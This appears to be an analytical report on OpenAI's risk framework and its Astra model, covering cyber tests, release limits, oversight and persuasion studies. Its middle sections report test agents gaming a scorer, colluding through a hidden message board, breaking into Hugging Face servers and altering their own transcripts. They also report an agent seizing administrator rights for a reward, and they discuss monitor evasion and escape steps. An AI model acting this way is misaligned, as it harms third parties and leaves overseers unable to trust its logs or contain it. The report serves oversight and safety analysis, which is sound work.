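OpenAI based its rating largely on tests that its own experts supervised. They gave Astra source code and ordinary research tools and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. When they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, it succeeded in another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

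Automated tests gave similar results. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about those flaws in training. The company therefore built a version with 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two zero-days during the test.

Irregular's results are more mixed. Of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra found some serious flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

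The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's public account of its expert-led tests describes success against a browser and an operating system, so in September someone could reasonably have argued that Astra fell short. The case for the rating became stronger in December. In Zero Energy, the same model received only a goal, devised new techniques and took over a hardened network, which is close to meeting the other criterion for Critical. OpenAI was right not to wait for that result, because by then Astra had been on the market for three months.

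### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's 2025 rule that it must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first in a series of announcements that show what the company decided and when.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it did |
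|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Announced stricter isolation, access limits, encryption and monitoring; paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Said it had defined stronger requirements and started to put them in place; some Astra training and testing went on, while much stayed paused |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release; had restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August |
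| 3 September | Critical | Began the release, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted |

Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once the company had formally rated Astra Critical, it took effect on 1 September. OpenAI had written its new requirements by then, so it would not have had to halt anything.

If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI is harder to defend. That day it halted only the parts of Astra's development that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the specification the rule called for. But it said in its 7 August announcement that it was still "implementing" many of the controls. On 18 August, it wrote that it had defined its requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but did not say whether it had finished by 7 August.

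The earlier date makes more sense. Halting is meant to prevent the development of a dangerous model before anyone knows what protection it needs, and Astra was no less dangerous in August than when OpenAI finished its assessment. OpenAI had also treated earlier models as High in biology just because it couldn't rule that out, and it would be odd to require more certainty at the higher threshold.

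OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to a written standard for High in its appendix. The announcements of August and early September describe the measures OpenAI chose for Astra, but they do not set out a separate Critical standard that an outsider could use to check those measures. In one of the more concrete requirements, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert of the most serious kind is false. The company's internal Safeguards Report has more detail, some of which OpenAI withholds because attackers could use it. Although that is a fair reason to withhold how a monitor works, it doesn't justify withholding how reliable the monitor has to be.

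On the public record, OpenAI complied with its rule on a loose reading, but probably not on a strict one. It delayed parts of Astra's development at real expense and strengthened its safeguards before release. But it wrote the requirements while deciding whether its model met them, and it had not published the updated framework it had expected to have in place first.

The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it ties the halt to specifying safeguards, which a company could do by writing a document. A separate part of the framework provides the more important protection by requiring that safeguards reduce the risk enough during development. OpenAI's best defence in August was that work that didn't yet meet the new requirements had stopped.

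### What the release restrictions do

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version of Astra refuses advanced security work, including writing exploits to demonstrate that a flaw is real. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under the normal restrictions and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The restrictions therefore depend heavily on OpenAI knowing who its users are, and the company lists stolen accounts among the risks.

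Ordinary users may also try to trick the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of such attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, or higher, because a determined attacker can choose the tricks that work best. An attacker also needs help with many steps, so one successful trick may not be enough to complete an attack.

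### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who fix them as to the people who exploit them. Defenders have some advantages, because they can study their own source code, test their systems without hiding, and start work before a new model is released to the public. After OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra wrote reports and fixes for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI notified the software's makers.

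AISI used AI models to look for flaws in its own live systems. Several models found critical flaws that nobody had noticed before, and the best models combined flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws. Having the models read source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise, so experienced engineers had to work out which reports were right. A small organisation without such engineers would get less from the same model.

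In the long run, AI's ability to find software flaws could favour defence. If software makers run strong models on every product before they sell it, attackers will have fewer flaws left to find. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this, based on the history of earlier flaw-finding programs.

A software flaw remains open to attack after it is found, until the maker has written and tested a repair and every organisation that uses the software has installed it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. A company that promptly updates 99% of its 500 machines still has five that an attacker can use. Some hospitals and factories run equipment so old that its maker no longer repairs it. AI speeds up the search for flaws for both attackers and defenders, but it does much less to speed up fixes that have to wait for a hospital's budget or a factory's next planned shutdown.

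Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or repair them. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that only the urgency of his advice was new.

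Restrictions like those on Astra are meant to give defenders a head start, but they can also slow defenders down. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate work as misuse and block it. A village clinic is also unlikely to apply to a programme like Daybreak Blue, which a large bank could probably get into.

Defenders also have less time to prepare before openly available models catch up with the frontier. AISI found that a leading model with open weights trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Anyone can run such a model without an AI company being able to monitor, refuse or ban them. A hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system, and starts on the day a new capability appears at the frontier, would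 be exposed for five to eight months to attackers using open models with that capability.

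## Could an AI system cause severe harm by acting or improving on its own?

In the cyber tests described so far, a person chose the target and told the model to attack it. An AI system could also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2023 OpenAI covered this possibility with a single category called model autonomy. In 2025 it divided the category because it had come to see separate risks that need different tests. One risk is that a model carries out a harmful series of actions without anyone directing it. Another is that AI speeds up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than people can find and guard against them, which could happen even if every model involved did exactly what it was told.

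### Acting without human direction

Four of OpenAI's Research Categories cover harmful independent action. One is long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction. This includes deceiving people where the plan requires it, for instance by persuading a help desk to reset a password.

Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. It meets OpenAI's definition only if it leads to severe harm without the model using any ability from a Tracked Category. A model that kept itself running by hacking into servers would therefore count under cybersecurity. This makes the category rather narrow, since hacking is an obvious way for an escaped model to find computers to run on.

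The other two are sandbagging, or underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards, which can include colluding with the AI models a company uses to monitor other models. For both, OpenAI looks at propensity (whether a model tends to do it) as well as ability. Propensity is much harder to test. Evaluators can instruct a model to do badly on a biology test and check whether they can detect it, but they can't reproduce every situation in which the model might do so unprompted.

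In May 2026 OpenAI grouped these dangers under loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A middle-tier model is about as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A top-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and its developers can no longer rule out that it is evading their control.

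### Can a model copy itself?

When the Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4, it found them ineffective at replicating. Later models have done much better. AISI tests models on skills related to replication, and the best success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to 2025.

A model with a 60% success rate on separate skills could have a much lower chance of escaping, because it would have to combine them. Suppose escaping took five steps: getting out of the company's network, obtaining money, renting computers, installing a copy and keeping it hidden. A model that managed each step 60% of the time would complete all five in about 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, and resistance from other people would lower it. AISI ran its tests in controlled settings, whereas on the open internet a cloud company might ask for identification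 or close a suspicious account. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it couldn't hide a copy of itself on an ordinary laptop.

The results suggest that models' lack of skill is becoming a weaker protection against escape. They don't show whether a model would try to escape without instructions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about what models do without instructions comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

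OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

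Most of the trouble started with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success, but they wrote in their reasoning that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that fooling the scorer seemed to be the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking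 for solutions online, but in both accounts they were trying to pass a test.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around, so the codes the agents already had would have passed. Instead, they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

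OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as its timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Investigated a security alert and advised that the test need not stop |
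| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and reported a flaw to its maker |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed the attack |
| 19–21 July | | Noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in, then told Hugging Face and the public |

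Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders who handled incidents did not grasp the message board's significance when staff first found it.

The break-in fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy fairly well. The agents carried out a cyberattack over several days with no human direction. They also got around the controls meant to contain them, which counts as undermining safeguards. They weren't sandbagging, since they were trying to get higher scores than they had earned, and the attack didn't depend on a model copying itself. The known damage was far below even the lower bar for severe harm in OpenAI's 2026 framework.

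### What the incident shows about intent

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models didn't know they were hacking and were just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI called the attack a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

The transcripts support only part of this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly took part. An agent with no wish to hurt Hugging Face can still take part while writing that the attack is wrong, so the absence of malice gave little protection.

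Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a general inclination to help "peers" and a belief that the group's research was useful. Some of these agents had less to lose because they had already seen a code obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to use improvised channels when the tool was off. It had also unknowingly rewarded models for some kinds of cheating. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this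 kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

This explanation suggests a learned habit of getting past obstacles, which doesn't require hatred of people or a long-term plan for power. But a model with that habit could still treat human oversight as another obstacle. Christiano's warning, discussed below, is based partly on the concern that reinforcement learning could reward agents for resisting control and hiding what they do.

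OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. That is a large improvement, but the number of remaining attacks depends on the number of runs. If the rate fell from one attack in ten runs to one in 1,000, a million runs would still produce 1,000 attacks.

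Some important questions about intent remain open. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to cover such questions after serious incidents, in investigations that could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days and couldn't put questions to the main model involved. They read about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

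The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of what caused their behaviour, but it may not be a full account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that such reasoning doesn't always match a model's real motivations. In this case the agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that they were hiding a different aim.

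People choosing safeguards need to know whether agents will cross a boundary they recognise when doing so appears to help with a task. Hundreds of agents did so in this incident. Their motives matter less for choosing safeguards. The incident is much weaker evidence that present models seek power for its own sake or would resist being switched off.

### Watching the models

Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that drove the attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, mainly models its staff used for practical work and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

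The token-by-token monitoring that OpenAI now requires works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful AI systems. These systems check the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams.

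Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. A company that spent $10 million running monitored models would spend about $2 million more on monitoring them. The percentage varies a lot between kinds of work.

OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. But OpenAI had expanded the system after learning exactly what went wrong in this incident, and the next one may look different.

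An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, a security tool raised an alarm and staff connected it to the message board, but the test continued. The more important change may therefore be the rule that staff should pause a run after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

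That rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about one in 1,000 of them. Staff would have to clear 30 false alarms, each within half an hour, or halt safe work. They might soon make the monitor less sensitive or dismiss alerts without checking them. Passing suspicious cases through several stages should reduce false alarms, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

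Monitoring also depends on accurate records. At least a fifth of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' transcripts expressed interest in tampering with them, and about 7% succeeded in making the transcript show something other than what had happened. The examples the investigators found were small trials, but more extensive tampering would be harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues describe, unless the two reports refer to different records. Outside readers can't tell whether they do, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust the logs.

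AI models used as monitors might also collude with the agents they watch. OpenAI lists collusion with oversight models as a danger, and the agents in the July incident were inclined to help other agents. The incident didn't test whether a monitor would collude, because no AI monitor was watching. A monitor trained differently from the agent, or a simple detector that can't hold a conversation, would be harder to persuade than a monitor much like the agent.

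OpenAI has since added other safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training systems, so that staff can find weaknesses first. It still depends on monitoring and isolation during training because it can't yet rely fully on alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend.

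These measures suit models whose reasoning people can read and whose abilities they roughly understand. The middle tier of OpenAI's loss-of-control scale covers models that could evade monitoring of their reasoning. In the proposal covered by Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Few people expect humans to build such a system without AI's help, so the risk depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself.

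### When research outruns oversight

OpenAI's definition of AI self-improvement includes any way AI speeds up AI research, such as by writing software, running experiments or suggesting new training methods, even if the model doesn't rewrite its own code.

A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good assistant, with the skill of a mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either early, from an agent that is better at research than any human scientist, or later, from a faster pace of progress. That pace would mean completing a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and keeping this up for several months.

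If four weeks is a fifth of the old time, a generation used to take about 20 weeks. At the old pace, a safety team that needed eight weeks to test a new model and adjust its safeguards would finish 12 weeks before the next generation arrived. At the Critical pace, it would finish just as the second successor arrived, without having assessed either of the newer models. At that pace, the laboratory trial of novices that took more than a year would span about 13 generations.

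This is why OpenAI treats acceleration as dangerous in itself. Faster research could also produce better medicines and safeguards, and some safety work would speed up too. But a study that has to wait for people to learn laboratory skills, or for a government to pass a law, can't go five times faster just because the models have improved.

OpenAI's definitions have some weaknesses. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a model is as useful as a mid-career engineer, especially if it is brilliant at some tasks and careless at others. The later sign of Critical is easier to recognise, but if OpenAI waited for three months of sustained acceleration, about three new generations of models would appear before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The early sign should prevent that delay, provided the company can agree on what counts as a superhuman researcher.

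The required safeguards are also uneven. For a model rated High in this category, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls, although the model would be helping to build its successors. A research assistant that quietly introduced flaws into training code could do lasting damage. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, so it is odd that it requires no equivalent here.

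### How much AI research does AI already do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a project takes 100 days, Claude takes over 26 days' worth of the work, and it finishes that part instantly. People still need 74 days for the rest, so the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, then:

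speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

Even if *s* is enormous, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

On this simple model, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work before research could reach OpenAI's Critical pace. Going from 80% to 95% would then raise the maximum speedup from five times to 20 times, so a slow start is poor evidence that the later stages will also be slow.

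The model assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but AI agents could also run thousands of extra experiments that nobody would have had time for. It also assumes that people spend no time on work that AI leads. In practice they have to check the results, which may take longer than doing the easy parts themselves. Anthropic's 26% measures who leads the work, which is not quite the same as time saved.

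METR, which is outside the AI companies, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. AISI does much the same for cyber tasks, but METR requires the model to succeed only half the time. That length has grown rapidly for several years, which suggests that models can take on larger pieces of research. But METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit. The tasks also have clearer goals than most research, where people often have to decide what is worth trying. And researchers would hesitate to give a model an important two-day job if it fails at such jobs half the time.

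### Will the progress feed on itself?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of its non-profit parent in September 2026. A day later he warned of a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

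Christiano argues that AI systems able to fully automate AI research would improve the methods used to train models, producing better AI researchers that would make further improvements. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace over that period, and much faster than the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical threshold. This could produce systems far more capable than people before anyone had found a reliable way to align them. Christiano expects that people would then permanently lose control, and that most of them could die.

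He acknowledges that the evidence for such an explosion is uncertain. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued the same month that the feedback has so far been too weak to produce one, and Cunningham and colleagues find the same.

The disagreement is about whether each generation of AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first.

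Suppose the current generation of AI took 20 weeks to develop and each new one requires 1.5 times as much work as the last. If each generation makes research 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 25 weeks (20 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2) and the one after that about 31. AI speeds up the research, but each generation still takes longer than the last. If each generation instead doubles the speed of research, the next three take 15 weeks, about 11 weeks and about eight weeks. If that pattern continued, any number of generations would in theory fit into 80 weeks.

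No real process could continue like that forever. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a thousand AI scientists waiting for the same computers may achieve little more than a hundred would. Making more chips requires new factories, which take years to build. Christiano thinks automated research could overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, at least for long enough to matter. He could be right if better algorithms let researchers learn as much from smaller experiments. But if the most informative experiments must be as large as the models, a shortage of computing power will hold research back much sooner.

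Naam and Christiano could both be right, because Naam is describing the feedback so far and Christiano is forecasting what happens once AI can do all the research. Anthropic's figures fit the sceptics' account of the present. They are only weak evidence against Christiano's forecast, since the simple model above predicts just a modest acceleration when AI leads a quarter of the work. But they don't confirm it either, because the remaining three quarters may include the tasks hardest to automate, such as choosing a promising question or recognising that an apparently successful result is wrong.

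A useful test over the next year would be whether progress speeds up as AI leads a larger share of the work. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research and new models still arrived no faster, that would be strong evidence against a runaway process. If the pace doubled and then doubled again, waiting for further proof would be dangerous, because oversight might already be falling behind.

### Companies measuring themselves

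Most of this evidence comes from the companies competing to build the systems. Anthropic decided what counts as leading a piece of research and used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI decides whether its researchers' new assistants are good enough to reach High. Such companies have reasons to err in either direction, since a high figure can impress investors and a low one can avoid the delay and expense that come with reaching a threshold.

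OpenAI has published a record of its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of text prediction that it wants the industry to use for shared thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, notes that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much better at research without their scores getting much closer to the next threshold.

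Christiano, who now sits on the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work, said the world should judge every AI developer, including OpenAI, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a partial precedent. OpenAI chose its scope and could remove confidential material, but Wijk and colleagues read the raw transcripts and disagreed with the company about the agents' motive. Independent researchers could similarly examine a sample of the projects behind a figure like Anthropic's 26% and check how much of the work the model had done.

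## Why is persuasion the disputed category?

Persuasion is the only one of OpenAI's four original categories that the company later dropped entirely. It came first on the Preparedness team's list in October 2023, and about 70% of entrants in the Preparedness Challenge stressed it. Around that time, Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

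The December 2023 framework rated persuasion on a four-level scale. A model at Medium could be as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A model at High could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and one at Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content had been rare because it took people a lot of effort to produce, whereas a model could generate content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards.

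In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and didn't make it a Research Category either. The company said the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would rely instead on its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

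Persuasion returned thirteen months later as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's governance framework. Unlike the framework's other three risk areas, it has no risk tiers, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The EU's Code of Practice also changed in how it treats persuasion during drafting. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that some Members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code includes harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI by setting a capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

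### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

In 2023 OpenAI defined its persuasion category as risks from convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It also put tests for deception and social engineering in that category, although persuasion need not involve either.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A doctor who talks a nervous patient into having a vaccine is persuading them. Deception means deliberately leading someone to believe something false, as when a chatbot invents a statistic to win an argument. Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement or bypassing it. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it will suffer if he logs off is manipulating him. Manipulation can also use true statements, such as by showing a frightened voter nothing but accurate reports of rare crimes.

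In 2026, OpenAI defined harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The word "distortion" implies that people would have behaved differently if nobody had interfered with their judgement, but OpenAI doesn't explain how an evaluator could show that.

The experiments described below measure persuasion, which can be good for people. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A safeguard that made a model less persuasive about everything would also remove this benefit. A biology filter has a similar drawback, but a request for help with a pathogen is easier to recognise than an argument that has become manipulative.

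### Three threat models

The most familiar worry is influence at scale. A government or political campaign could use a model to hold millions of conversations at once, each responding to a particular voter's objections. The model would only need to be cheap to run and somewhat more persuasive than whatever the voter would otherwise have heard.

An attacker might instead pressure one key person, such as an official who can approve a payment or an engineer with access to model weights. A misaligned model could do the same to the people who oversee it. Suppose 200 employees could copy a company's weights, and a model had a 1% chance of persuading each of them to do it. If those chances were independent, it would persuade at least one person about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An employee who refused might raise the alarm, but the calculation shows why an average effect can be misleading when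 persuading one person is enough.

Emotional dependence works more slowly. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may come to trust it more than their friends, and may follow its advice even when that advice is bad for them. This could harm the user directly, and it could also give whoever controls the chatbot influence over the user.

### What makes a model persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

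Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word argument the model had written.

OpenAI's original list specified *individualized* persuasion, but personalising the arguments increased the shift by only 0.43 points on average. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, while others also received details such as age and party affiliation. No method added more than one point. A chatbot that stores years of private conversations would have much more information about its user, so these results don't rule out more effective tailoring.

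Giving people a lot of information worked best. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive.

This approach also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would get about 30% of their claims wrong, compared with an average of 16%. But telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a model can mislead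 people even if nobody has asked it to deceive them.

Training also mattered more than size. The researchers improved a small open model by having another model choose the reply most likely to persuade from at least 12 options. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, and OpenAI's ban on political campaigning would not apply to them.

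### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

A campaign that uses AI might otherwise have hired skilled people, so the most useful comparison is with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues among earlier signs that models could match or beat ordinary people recruited online. The paper reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested models against stronger opponents.

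Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
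|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, but these debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. As part of the coaching, they practised against the AI, learned how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and could see what the AI would have written in their place.

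The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. This suggests that the AI was winning through the volume of its arguments rather than special insight into the people it was talking to.

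It also suggests that a company could shorten its model's replies about politics as a safeguard, although people who wanted a thorough answer would lose out. Accuracy may matter more, because the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If listeners can't detect false claims, much of the responsibility for accuracy falls on the companies that train and run the models.

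The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings or betraying an employer.

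### From a shifted opinion to a vote

A shift of ten points on a 100-point scale doesn't show how many people changed sides, because many may have moved slightly while staying on the same side. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the people who changed sides. Among those who initially opposed a policy, 48% of the people who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

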